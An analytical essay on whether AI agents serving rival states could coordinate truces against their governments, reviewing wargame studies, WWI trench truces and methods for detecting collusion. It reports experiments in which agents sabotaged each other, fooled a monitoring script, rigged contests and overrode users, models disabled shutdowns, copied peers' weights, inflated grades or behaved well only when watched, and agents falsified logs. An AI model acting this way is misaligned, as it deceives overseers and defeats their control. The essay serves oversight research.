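The counts out of 14 include both sides of each model's match against itself. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, while strategic ones threaten the enemy's homeland. Payne found that at least one side used tactical weapons in 95 percent of matches. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* gives 95 percent as the share of matches with nuclear threats, not use, but the counts for each model show that use was common.

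Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the original lines, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its own violence only a quarter of the time.

The models also misled each other. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but 70 percent of its mid-level actions were more violent than what it had announced. Two agents in the port would face the same problem if they tried to arrange a truce, because an agent's honesty about small matters would be weak evidence that it would keep its word on large ones.

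GPT-5.2 came closest to cooperating against its own side when it played itself. The match lasted the full 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, even though one was slowly losing territory. Correlated behaviour, with each copy holding back independently, is a better explanation than cooperation, because GPT-5.2 was almost as restrained against Claude in the same scenario, where Claude attacked it and won. Comparing the two matches is only a rough test of whether GPT-5.2's restraint depended on its opponent.

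In the other matches between copies of the same model, two Claude players reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and two Gemini players reached the nuclear level on the first. This gives little support to the argument that near-copies will cooperate. However, each model played only one such match, and the players may not have known that they were facing copies.

Deadlines made GPT-5.2 far more aggressive. It lost all four of its open-ended matches against other models but won six of the eight that had a deadline. In one match with a deadline, it acted with restraint for 18 turns and then ordered a wide nuclear campaign on the last turn. An accident turned that campaign into all-out war. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack, because GPT-5.2's actions had so often been milder than its threats. This fits the game theory prediction that restraint in a repeated game fails in the last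 round when the players know it is the last.

Payne's results are weaker evidence about truces that would benefit both sides, because the game barely allowed for them. One side's territorial gain was always the other's loss, and in some scenarios a leader was told that the opportunity might not come again. Payne describes an earlier tournament with Baptiste Alloui-Cros in which models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. OpenAI's models cooperated even when opponents took advantage of them, while Gemini exploited cooperative opponents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since Payne's nuclear tournament, but nobody seems to have published a rerun with them.

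A larger test from August suggests that results depend heavily on the test's format. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight American and Chinese models what a state should do in various crises, with no live opponent. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use more often than any other model, but in only 1.9 percent of its answers.

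The models had many more chances to use nuclear weapons in Payne's matches, where the two sides together made about 31 decisions on average. If each decision had an independent 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, about 45 percent of matches would include it. Match length could therefore explain part of the difference, and the rest probably comes from the rules, the models and the presence of an opponent.

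Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times in identical runs, and on average a model gave the same answer every time to only 43 percent of the escalation questions. A partner-swap test would therefore need many runs, since an agent might behave differently after a swap by chance.

### Three agents with incompatible jobs

Agents did make truces in an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, although the early stages looked much like the fight in the port. Anthropic asked three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one program on a shared machine. It told each copy to use a different programming language, and none of them knew about the others at first. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each model it tested.

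All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept finding and stopping each other's programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. One agent writing in Rust planned to make its program identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone. The agents had no orders to attack anyone, and they fought because the others were in the way.

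How the fights ended depended heavily on the model. In 98 percent of runs with Mythos 5, all three agents agreed to a truce. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent locked the others out or the fight was never settled.

The 98 percent figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some runs one agent won by force before the agents undid that result and agreed to a truce. Anthropic warns that more capable models can use force more quickly and are not necessarily better at coordinating. If one agent in the port were much stronger than the other, it might win immediately and, because its orders are to keep intruders out, have no reason to let the loser back in.

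Anthropic suspects that agents settle when they consider what the others are trying to do, and that the older models kept escalating because they did not. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and a difference in training could also explain why the newer models behaved differently. Greater intelligence can also make outcomes worse for a group, as *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) found for populations of agents that compete for scarce resources.

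Many of the truces were open. Agents wrote apologies in the project's files, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. If agents in the port did the same, their governments could learn of the truce from them.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents chose a programming language without involving a human. They agreed to compare the languages' performance in a contest, which they ran themselves. One Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to get caught. The losing agents then handed over the project and abandoned their users' instructions.

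These contests are the clearest example in these experiments of agents with opposing tasks making a bargain that overrode their instructions. The bargains were unauthorised coordination, but whether they were collusion is less clear. The losing users did not get the language they asked for, but without a deal they might have had no working program at all. Anthropic recorded how the fights ended, but its report does not measure what each user gained or lost.

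Agents serving rival states would probably reach fewer truces. The three agents in each run were copies of one model working on an ordinary software project. One Mythos Preview agent hesitated to lock the others out because this might harm "real colleagues". A military agent with orders to remove an enemy would have less reason to hesitate, and the two sides would have no shared superior to settle the dispute.

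An agent in the port would also have to decide whether to believe an offer. In a separate test, Anthropic had agents choose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Anthropic did not warn the agents that any scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62 percent. Agents that are better at spotting lies could make a truce with less risk of accepting a false offer.

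### Protecting another model

The agents in Anthropic's experiment had a practical reason to settle, because fighting kept them all from finishing their work. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether a model will help another model when it has no such reason. The study tested five American and three Chinese models for peer-preservation, which means disobeying instructions in order to prevent another model's shutdown or deletion.

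*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a later replication, describes the scenarios. In each one, the model worked for a fictional company, and doing its job properly would lead to the loss of another model, its "peer". Nobody asked the model to protect the peer.

| Task | How a model could protect its peer |
|---|---|
| Grade the peer's work, which is bad enough to trigger a shutdown | Raise the grade |
| Grade the peer with access to the shutdown settings | Switch the shutdown off |
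| Grade the peer both with and without apparent monitoring | Follow the rules only when someone seems to be watching |
| Move or delete files on a server that also holds the peer's weights | Copy the weights to another server |

All eight models protected their peers in at least some trials. Gemini 3 Flash disabled a trusted peer's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97 percent (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). Claude Haiku 4.5 acted more openly, refusing the task, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that its peer deserved an appeal.

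The researchers also varied the record of past dealings between the two models, which described the peer as cooperative, neutral or uncooperative, with trust scores of 9.5, 5.2 and 2.1 out of 10. Models protected cooperative peers more, but they also protected some uncooperative ones. This is relevant to the port, where an agent would have a hostile history with its opponent. But the uncooperative peers worked for the same company as the model, which is quite different from working for an enemy state.

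Some models also protected themselves more when they had a peer. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism 31 percent of the time with a peer and 1 percent of the time without one. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports a similar effect in a separate test of four models. Self-preservation rose from 1 to 43 percent for GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. However, the test also found a pattern of full compliance.

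The high rates are weaker evidence of cooperation between rival systems than they appear. American and Chinese models both protected peers, but the results don't show that a model from one country would protect a peer it knew was from the other. The peer, which the models knew through its answers, its weights or a record of past dealings, also did nothing in return. The results are therefore evidence that models may be inclined to help each other, but they don't show two systems coordinating.

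Anthropic's agents also seemed to have no inclination to protect their peers when they began stopping each other's programs. Stopping a program is less drastic than deleting a model, so the two findings do not contradict each other. Together, they suggest that a model may protect a peer in one situation but attack a peer that gets in its way in another.

Critics doubt that the models were loyal to other AI systems. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai points out that the models learned from writing by humans, who tend to protect each other. Other critics suggest that the models recognised the scenario as a simulation and played along. Yujin Potter replied that the researchers had never claimed the models had a genuine motive to protect their peers. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) likewise describes "peer-preservation"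 as a label for the models' behaviour.

Models may also avoid harming anyone, human or AI. The researchers suggested either a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity" (Fortune, 2026). The replication tested this by replacing the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. It found no significant difference across four models in how much the models protected humans and AI systems.

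That result counts against loyalty specifically to AI, but it is not conclusive. The main part of the replication used 50 runs per condition, so it could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. Some of the original rates have also been hard to reproduce. *Peer preservation in LLMs* confirmed that models usually protect cooperative peers more, but its figures for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 points. The original researchers also got different results when they reran that model.

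The reason an agent holds back matters to a government because it affects when the agent would do so. An agent with a general aversion to harm might also hold back against human hackers, while one that was loyal to other AI systems would hold back only against those systems. A government could test this by having its agent defend a practice network against human and AI attackers. If the agent was only playing a role, changing the story in its instructions might be enough to change its behaviour.

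### The missing experiment

What each experiment rewarded helps explain why the results differ. Violence won territory in Payne's game, so the models fought. In Anthropic's experiment, endless fighting kept all the models from finishing, and the newer ones usually stopped. In the peer-preservation tests, helping a peer usually had little downside for the model, and many models did so. Researchers have not yet shown what happens when a truce would benefit two rival agents but hurt one of their governments.

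Researchers could test this by assigning an American model and a Chinese one to rival states and having them meet hundreds of times in a simulated network, without telling either one when the contact will end. This is already practical because anyone can download several of the leading Chinese models. Each government could order its agent to "protect the records" in some runs and "defeat the intruder" in others, to test whether naming an enemy prevents a truce.

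The experiment would have to score each government separately from its agent. The cost of a truce to a government is

cost = government's score if its agent keeps fighting − government's score under the truce.

Researchers could estimate the first score by having the same opponent face a control agent that never holds back. If a government in the port values a day of fighting at 1 and a day of truce at 0, it loses 1 for each day of truce. If it values a day of truce at 3, it gains 2 a day from the agent's restraint. An agent that kept the truce in both cases might be following its own interests rather than its government's.

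Researchers should also replace one agent's partner with a different model, and separately with a simple program that ignores everything the agent does. They should run forced-deviation tests like those in the pricing experiments. Giving the agents a place to leave messages in only some runs would help separate bargains from tacit cooperation. They should also check the daily reports, because a truce that both agents disclose would not be secret.

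All this would take many runs. Suppose an agent makes a truce with one opponent in 10 percent of runs and with another in 30 percent. Researchers would need about 62 runs with each opponent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Payne's six matches per pairing are far too few, but Anthropic's 120 runs per model would be enough.

Governments might also use teams of agents instead of single ones. In a study of simulated AI organisations, Anthropic found that teams with a common goal reached more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. The experiment should therefore compare single agents with teams on each side.

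The agents might realise that the conflict is simulated. An agent that thinks nothing real is at stake might make a truce or attack more readily than it would in a real network. Researchers could compare runs in which the reasoning trace mentions a test with runs in which it does not, although a model could recognise a test without writing this down.

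## Have human agents of rival states done this before?

Soldiers in the First World War kept truces with the enemy that their commanders had forbidden, often without exchanging a word. From late 1914, British and French troops faced German troops across fixed trench lines in France and Belgium. In quiet sectors, many of them avoided killing each other for periods of a few minutes to several months, a practice known as "live and let live". This is the closest human precedent for the truce in the port, because soldiers on both sides had orders to attack and misled their superiors.

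Most of the evidence comes from *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980) by the British sociologist Tony Ashworth, who collected diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions. In *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, a chapter first published in 1984, Axelrod uses this material to argue that the soldiers were playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### How the truces began and lasted

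Some early truces began at mealtimes. In November 1914, a British soldier noticed that the front went quiet after dark, when men from both sides were probably fetching their rations. After a couple of nights, the ration parties were laughing and talking on their way back. Heavy rain also stopped the fighting, and sometimes neither side resumed when the weather improved. These pauses began as correlated behaviour and became tacit cooperation once each side held back because the other did.

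Other truces were explicit. Soldiers arranged them by shouting or signalling, and in one sector they set aside the hour from 8 to 9 a.m. for "private business". Commanders could easily suppress these agreements. After they court-martialled several soldiers and punished whole battalions, open truces became rare, but tacit ones continued. A government that blocked all messages between two AI agents might likewise suppress explicit agreements but not tacit ones.

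Predictable shelling allowed soldiers to obey their orders and reassure the enemy at the same time. One British colonel knew the German guns' targets and timing so exactly that he could walk towards a place under fire, knowing the shelling would stop before he arrived. German soldiers could set their watches by a British gun that fired at seven every evening and always hit the same spot. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare* adds that soldiers deliberately aimed high and that patrols pretended not to see each other. A cyber agent could do something similar by sending the same harmless probe at the same hour each day, which it could truthfully list as an attack in its daily report.

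Each side also showed that it could do real harm if the other broke the truce. German snipers fired at the wall of a cottage until they had cut a hole in it. Soldiers often answered a breach with two or three times the force, and one British officer wrote that the Germans sent back three rifle grenades for every one they received. Axelrod thinks that the side that started an exchange usually accepted the heavier reply and stopped. Two AI agents that had learned to triple each attack but not to stop would go from one attack to more than 2,000 by the seventh reply, perhaps within minutes.

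The artillery had less reason to hold back because its guns were far behind the trenches and hard to hit. The infantry therefore gave food to the artillery's forward observers and asked them not to start trouble. When German shells interrupted one truce, a German soldier climbed out of his trench and shouted an apology, blaming "that damned Prussian artillery". A truce in the port could have the same weakness if either government ran other cyber tools there that its agent didn't control.

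Truces lasted because the same units faced each other for long periods. The usual unit was a battalion of about 1,000 men, stationed 100 to 400 yards from the enemy. It was small enough to control its men and large enough for the enemy to hold it responsible for any attack from its part of the line. It changed places about every eight days with a battalion resting behind the front.

The truces survived troop rotation because outgoing soldiers explained the local rules to their replacements. Without that handover, a known departure date should weaken a truce, as a known last round weakens cooperation in a repeated game. Replacing the agent in the port every week might likewise do little to prevent coordination if each agent could leave notes for the next.

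### How commanders broke them up

Senior officers knew about the truces. One British staff officer was astonished to see German soldiers walking about within rifle range while the British ignored them, and he decided to stop it. Allied commanders wanted constant fighting because they expected Germany to run out of men first, so even equal losses would help them win. The truces were collusion because they kept soldiers alive but worked against what their commanders wanted.

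It was much harder to tell which units were only pretending to fight. In a memorandum of 5 February 1915, copied in McCluskey's forum thread *British Trench Raids*, a British headquarters drew attention "again" to "the importance of constant activity". Soldiers could satisfy a vague order like this by making noise. Orders that required evidence were harder to evade, though this depended on the kind of evidence.

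| Order | Evidence that reached headquarters | How soldiers could evade the order |
|---|---|---|
| Keep firing | Reports of when the firing took place and how much ammunition it used | Fire high, or at the same place and time every day |
| Patrol the ground between the trenches | A piece of enemy barbed wire | Keep a coil of enemy wire and cut off a piece whenever headquarters asked |
| Raid the enemy's trench | Prisoners, or the raiders' own dead and wounded | No reliable way |

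Raids involved between ten and two hundred men, with orders to kill or capture enemy soldiers in their own trenches. Headquarters followed the results closely. The Western Front Association's *General Sir Douglas Haig's Trench Raid Map* describes a 1916 map on which the British commander's staff glued strips of paper with the results of 225 raids by both sides. Axelrod credits raids with destroying the truces, although the British had introduced raids partly to show their French allies that they were doing their share. After a raid, neither side knew when or where the next attack would come, and headquarters could order more raids in return, so the local soldiers could no longer let the fighting die down.

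Soldiers understood why raids were so hard to fake. *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* (Northcott and Alexandrova, 2015) quotes a short story by one of them, taken from Ashworth's book. In the story, British soldiers who have to carry out a raid offer money and a dog to any German who will volunteer as a prisoner. The Germans refuse but hand over the body of a man who has just died, which satisfies headquarters. Ashworth points out that the story is fiction.

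An order is therefore harder to evade when its result can be checked using evidence that soldiers cannot make themselves, store up or get from the enemy. Prisoners met this standard, but wire did not, and digital evidence often doesn't either. If a government told its agent to prove its aggression by stealing a file from the rival's server, the rival's agent could hand over a copy. A government would get better evidence by demanding damage that it could confirm independently, such as an outage that the rival's own staff complained about, but it would then have to order real harm to test its agent's obedience. Raids had the same drawback, and the Canadian War Museum notes that Canadian units regularly suffered heavy losses in them.

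### How far the trench evidence can be trusted

Ashworth used regimental archives to estimate that truces existed on the front about a quarter of the time. The estimate must be rough, because soldiers had good reason to keep truces out of official records. Truces occurred overwhelmingly between ordinary units, while elite units usually kept fighting.

The statistician Andrew Gelman rejects Axelrod's use of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which attacking is always the better choice in the short run. A soldier who fired revealed his position and might be shot, so Gelman argues in *Methodology as ideology* that soldiers held back to reduce their immediate risk. The port agents have the same reason to hold back if every attack exposes the attacker's tools. Gelman then has to explain why the soldiers fought at all. In a later summary for Good Authority, he says that commanders had to manipulate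 the situation to make them shoot.

Axelrod thinks attacking did benefit a unit, because killing enemy soldiers would improve its chances in any later major battle. Neither side of this dispute has measured the benefits and risks. Gelman's explanation works well for riflemen but less well for the artillery, which could shell the roads behind the enemy's trenches at little immediate risk. A British soldier wrote in 1915 that his side left the German ration wagons on those roads alone because the Germans would otherwise stop British rations too. This restraint was reciprocal, even if some of the other restraint was plain caution.

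Northcott and Alexandrova accept that reciprocity mattered but doubt that the prisoner's dilemma adds anything to Ashworth's history. Axelrod's favoured strategy, tit for tat, starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. If both sides had followed it, nobody would have broken a truce, yet breaches were frequent. The model also cannot explain why most of the front had no truce. Ashworth attributes much of this to elite units having different attitudes and incentives from ordinary ones.

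This criticism suggests that the scores alone won't predict whether two agents make a truce in the port case. The differences between models in Anthropic's three-agent experiment are consistent with that.

### Petrov and Milley

Two later cases, sometimes told as stories of officers who kept the peace on their own initiative, are not good examples of unauthorised coordination. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at the command centre of a satellite system for detecting American missiles when the system reported an attack. After about five minutes, he correctly decided that the report was false and recorded it as a malfunction. According to RFE/RL, sunlight reflected off clouds had registered as a launch, and the software that should have filtered out such errors had failed.

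No American knew about Petrov's alarm or held back in return, and the story reached the West only in the 1990s. But in WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017), Petrov recalls feeling that the people across the ocean were "just like me" and probably didn't want war. An AI adviser that distrusted a warning for similar reasons might prevent a war without coordinating with anyone.

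Petrov's decision may also have mattered less than people commonly believe. RallyPoint's *Stanislav Petrov* cites a 2006 statement by Russia's mission to the United Nations that nuclear retaliation required several sources to confirm an attack. His superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him over his paperwork.

General Mark Milley was the US president's most senior military adviser, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, near the end of Donald Trump's first term. On 30 October 2020 and 8 January 2021, he spoke by video link to his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng of the People's Liberation Army. American intelligence suggested that China feared an attack, and Milley assured Li that none was coming. In *Peril*, the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa called the conversations secret. They also claimed that Milley had promised to call Li before any attack, according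 to Task & Purpose's *Milley defends call to 'very nervous' Chinese officials*.

Some Republicans accused Milley of trying to get around the military's civilian leaders, The Washington Times (2021) reported. Trump called him treasonous and said that Milley had never told him about the calls. Milley replied in Senate testimony that he had coordinated each call with the staff of the defence secretary at the time (Rev, *Gen. Mark Milley Testimony on Calls with China Transcript*, 2021). Eight people sat in on the first call and eleven on the second. He said he had told the secretary of state and the White House chief of staff about the second call soon afterwards.

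In *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*, Milley says that Defence Secretary Mark Esper told him on 22 October to contact Li. He says the Chinese side asked on 31 December for the second call, and that his staff went over his talking points with a Pentagon office on 5 January. This is Milley's own account, but it names officials who could have contradicted it, so the calls were very unlikely to have been secret.

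The account contains no transcript, so it does not establish whether Milley promised a warning or whether anyone had approved such a promise. An AI negotiator could raise the same problem if its government had approved the talks but not everything the AI said in them. Trump's complaint also shows that a government may not be a single principal. The Pentagon can authorise a contact that the president knows nothing about. In the port, the unit that runs the agent might approve a truce without the head of state knowing.

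### Where the comparison with AI fails

The soldiers wanted to stay alive, and most were conscripts with little personal stake in the war. An AI agent has no comparable fear of death, though training may have given it a tendency to avoid being shut down. Soldiers on both sides had Christmas, mealtimes and the misery of the trenches in common, and models may share much culture through their training text. But Axelrod argues that the truces themselves led enemies to care about each other. An agent whose weights stay fixed while it works could change in this way only through its notes or other stored memory.

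Commanders could rotate their men or court-martial them, but they couldn't copy a unit and replay the same night a hundred times to see whether its shots always missed. A government can run this test on its own AI agent, as long as it can imitate the enemy well enough.

But copying also removes an obstacle to truces. In the trenches, a truce had to spread from one unit to its neighbours, and many units never joined. If a government used copies of one agent everywhere, a willingness to make truces could appear in every network at once. There could also be far more encounters. Axelrod counts hundreds of places along the front where units faced each other, while OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents for a single test. Even if one encounter in 1,000 led to a truce, 20,000 encounters would produce about 20.

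## What could one government detect by watching its own system?

A government in the port could closely examine only its own agent's side of the truce. It has that agent's instructions, everything the agent read, its reasoning trace and its commands. If it holds the model's weights, it can also record the model's internal activity. All it can see of the rival's agent is what that agent did in the network.

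Four explanations would fit such a record. The agent may have judged correctly that the drawbacks of attacking outweigh the benefits. Its behaviour may match the rival's because the two models share training. It may have made an error, such as mistaking the intruder for a maintenance tool. Or it may be tacitly cooperating with the rival, holding back only as long as the rival does.

### Three tests for a truce

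The government can try to tell these explanations apart by rerunning the encounter and changing one thing at a time. The swap test below replaces the agent's counterpart with one that is equally strong but attacks at random, whatever the agent does.

| Why the agent holds back | Swap the counterpart | Announce that the encounter is the last | Hide the counterpart's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound caution | Still holds back | Still holds back | Still holds back |
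| Correlated behaviour | Still holds back, but the newcomer no longer stops when the agent does | Still holds back | Still holds back |
| Error | Still holds back, unless the newcomer looks different | Still holds back | Could go either way, depending on what misled it |
| Tacit cooperation | Attacks, because restraint earns nothing in return | Attacks, because nobody can retaliate later | Holds back less, because it cannot check that the other side does |

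Only tacit cooperation predicts more attacks in all three tests. But an agent may also hold back to keep its tools secret for later jobs, and it would lose that reason if it thought all its work was ending. The government should therefore announce only that the agent won't meet this counterpart again.

There is good evidence that swapping partners can break up cooperation between simple programs. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, trained 500 pairs of Q-learning sellers and then formed 500 new pairs from sellers that had trained separately. The average profit gain fell from 0.65 to 0.14. This result also shows a weakness in using swaps as a test, because a government has to use an imitation of the rival's agent, and its own agent might cooperate with the real agent but not with the imitation.

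The last-encounter test gives mixed results with language models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play prisoner's dilemmas with the port's scores and told them there would be ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10, which is the pattern the table lists for tacit cooperation. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in round 10. An agent like that could keep a truce to the end because it generally tends to cooperate, and a government could mistake this for caution.

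A change in the last round doesn't prove reciprocity either. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), groups of models paid into a shared pool that had to reach a target by round 10. The Chinese model Qwen3-235B skipped its last payment 93 percent of the time, whether or not the group still needed the money. It seems to have reacted to the round number rather than to the other players.

A run in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) comes closer to the full pattern. Two firms chose how much to produce, and the researchers made one of them suddenly raise its output, much like the forced price cuts in the market experiments. The other firm's agent raised its output in response and lowered it once the first firm cut back. In the final round, that agent chose the output that earned it the most.

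### Tests that the agent may recognise

These tests have to run in a simulation. In the real network, the government cannot replace the rival's agent, and hiding the rival's moves would blind its own defender. Announcing that an encounter is the last could also set off a real attack.

But an agent that recognises the simulation might attack the imitation rival as ordered and still keep its truce with the real one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Within each closed-source family, the newest model did best. The transcripts were ordinary chats and coding sessions, so a simulated port might be easier or harder to recognise.

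More realistic wording may not stop models from recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined 37 open models and found that signs of recognition persisted after researchers rewrote the tests. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

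Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same after stating that they were being tested. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. A government with its model's weights could try the same adjustment. However, Hua and colleagues already knew how their model behaved outside tests, which is what the government would be trying to find out.

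### Comparing the agent with one that fights

An outcome screen compares what an agent achieves with what it should achieve without cooperation. Rival agents, unlike those that Nakamura and colleagues studied, have no joint task to measure against, so the government would need a control agent that always attacks. It could run this agent in the real network for a week, because it is free to replace its usual agent. If the control agent removed 40 hostile tools and the usual agent removed 5, the government would know that its usual agent was holding back, but not why. The week of fighting might also have ended a truce that the government would have liked to keep.

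A regret audit gives more detail. For each kind of action, an auditor calculates how much more the agent would have scored by replacing it with another action every time, given what the other side actually did. In the port's truce, holding back scores 3 a round and attacking would have scored 5, so the regret is 2. If every attack also exposed tools worth 3, attacking would have scored only 2, so there would be no regret and sound caution would explain the truce.

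*The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) notes that auditors need only data from normal operation to apply this idea to sellers. But *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) warns that an audit can clear colluding sellers if the auditor doesn't know their true costs, because a high price looks competitive for a seller with high costs. A government that overestimated the value of its agent's tools would likewise mistake a truce for caution. The audit also flags sellers whose software makes statistical errors, so high regret could indicate either error or tacit cooperation.

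Some coordination cannot be detected from either agent's own record. Suppose each agent in the port attacks on half of all days, chosen at random. The network has no attacks on a quarter of days if the agents choose independently, and on half of days if both follow the same random sequence. In both cases, each agent's own log shows attacks on a random half of days.

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for auctions. When bidders coordinate through a shared random signal that changes every round, a test of one bidder's history raises an alarm exactly as often as it would for an honest bidder, however much data it uses. The seller still earns less. For example, if two bidders each bid a random amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, the winning bid averages 2/3 when they choose independently and 1/2 when they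 always bid the same amount.

Comparing the two records solves part of the problem. In the researchers' simulations, tests on pairs of bidders detected the coordination. A government can make this comparison because it sees both its own agent's attacks and the rival's. But honest parties' actions are also correlated when they react to the same events. Xu and colleagues studied 39 bidders in auctions on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. To limit false alarms to 5 percent, they had to ignore correlations below a threshold that ranged from 0.50 to 0.81, depending on how they cleaned the data. Opponents in a contested network constantly react to each other, so the threshold there could be just as high.

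The researchers also measured correlated behaviour directly, using 20 models from 19 developers, and found that sharing a base model had a small but measurable effect. Two agents built on the same model but given different instructions had a correlation of 0.053 in the part of their bids that public information could not explain. For agents built on different models, the correlation was almost zero.

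### Comparing a partner with an outsider

A hidden message has to affect the agent that receives it. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, uses this to look for secret codes without decoding them. The method works on recorded conversations:

1. Take a moment when the suspected partner received a message, and reword the message without changing its meaning.
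2. Give the partner's recorded prompt to its model many times, with the original message and with the reworded one, and compare the actions it chooses.
3. Repeat this with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model that has the same role and public history but none of the partner's private instructions, memory or notes.
4. Subtract the outsider's change from the partner's.

The change is half the sum of the absolute differences, between the two messages, in how often the model chooses each action. Suppose the partner lowers its price in 90 percent of replies to the original message and in 30 percent of replies to the reworded one, and otherwise keeps it the same. Its change is ½(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. If the outsider lowers its price half the time in both cases, its change is 0 and the gap is 0.6.

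Denamganaï tested the method in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all running on a DeepSeek model. In some markets, two sellers had a code in which the first letter of a message meant "hold your price" or "lower it".

| Market | Gap between partner and outsider |
|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 |
| Joint bonus, no code | −0.01 |
| Joint bonus, intention stated openly | −0.10 |
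| Joint bonus and secret code | 0.59 |
| Code, with a stated intention that agrees | 0.48 |
| Code, with a stated intention that disagrees | 0.53 |

In the three kinds of market with a code, the 95 percent intervals were all above 0.29. An AI monitor that read only the sender's messages found no collusion in any of the 50 markets. When it read every seller's messages, it flagged 9 of the 10 markets where nobody was colluding, because honest sellers also talked openly about minimum prices.

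This method suits a single government because it needs only the listener's model and recorded prompts. The government could reword the file names and notes that the rival's agent left in the port and check whether its own agent acts differently. The prompts come from the real network, so they should give the agent fewer signs of a test than an invented scenario would. But the government could check only whether its own agent was receiving messages, because it has no access to the rival's model.

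The evidence so far covers one model and a code that the researchers supplied. The sender followed a script, and neither side tried to evade the test. The method cannot find a code that depends on what a message means, because rewording keeps the meaning. It also cannot detect tacit cooperation, because there is nothing to reword. Consistent with this, the markets with a joint bonus but no code showed no gap. If both governments' agents had learned the same code from a shared base model, the outsider would know it too and the gap would shrink. Denamganaï suggests using an outsider from a different company to check for this.

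### What reasoning traces and logs leave out

A government might expect a colluding agent's reasoning trace to conceal something. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested this with nine models in the standard pricing game. They compared the causes that each model named in its reasoning with the causes that statistical tests found in its prices. They also checked whether a model that wrote about competing or cooperating then priced that way. These are the results for five of the models in markets with two sellers:

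| Model | Profit gain | Match between stated and measured causes (1 = full match) | Gap between stated and actual intent (0 = no gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | 0.70 | 0.41 |

GPT-5 most accurately described what drove its prices, but still kept them well above the competitive level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded the most and described what drove its prices less accurately, but it was fairly honest about its intention to cooperate. An inspector who looked only for inconsistencies could pass both models.

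The study's subtitle states that monitoring reasoning traces cannot detect collusion, which overstates the findings. An inspector who searched the Claude traces for cooperative intent would have found it, as Lee and Park acknowledge. Across all nine models, the correlation between collusion and accuracy about causes was −0.30, which is not statistically significant. With so few models, a correlation would have to be at least about 0.7 in either direction to be significant. The study therefore shows that an honest trace does not rule out collusion, but it can't show that the two are unrelated.

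In the port, the agent might openly state its reason for the truce in its trace, for example that the other agent has stopped attacking. A government should search for such reasons as well as for signs of deception. It should also keep its own record of commands and results where the agent cannot edit it, since agents falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face.

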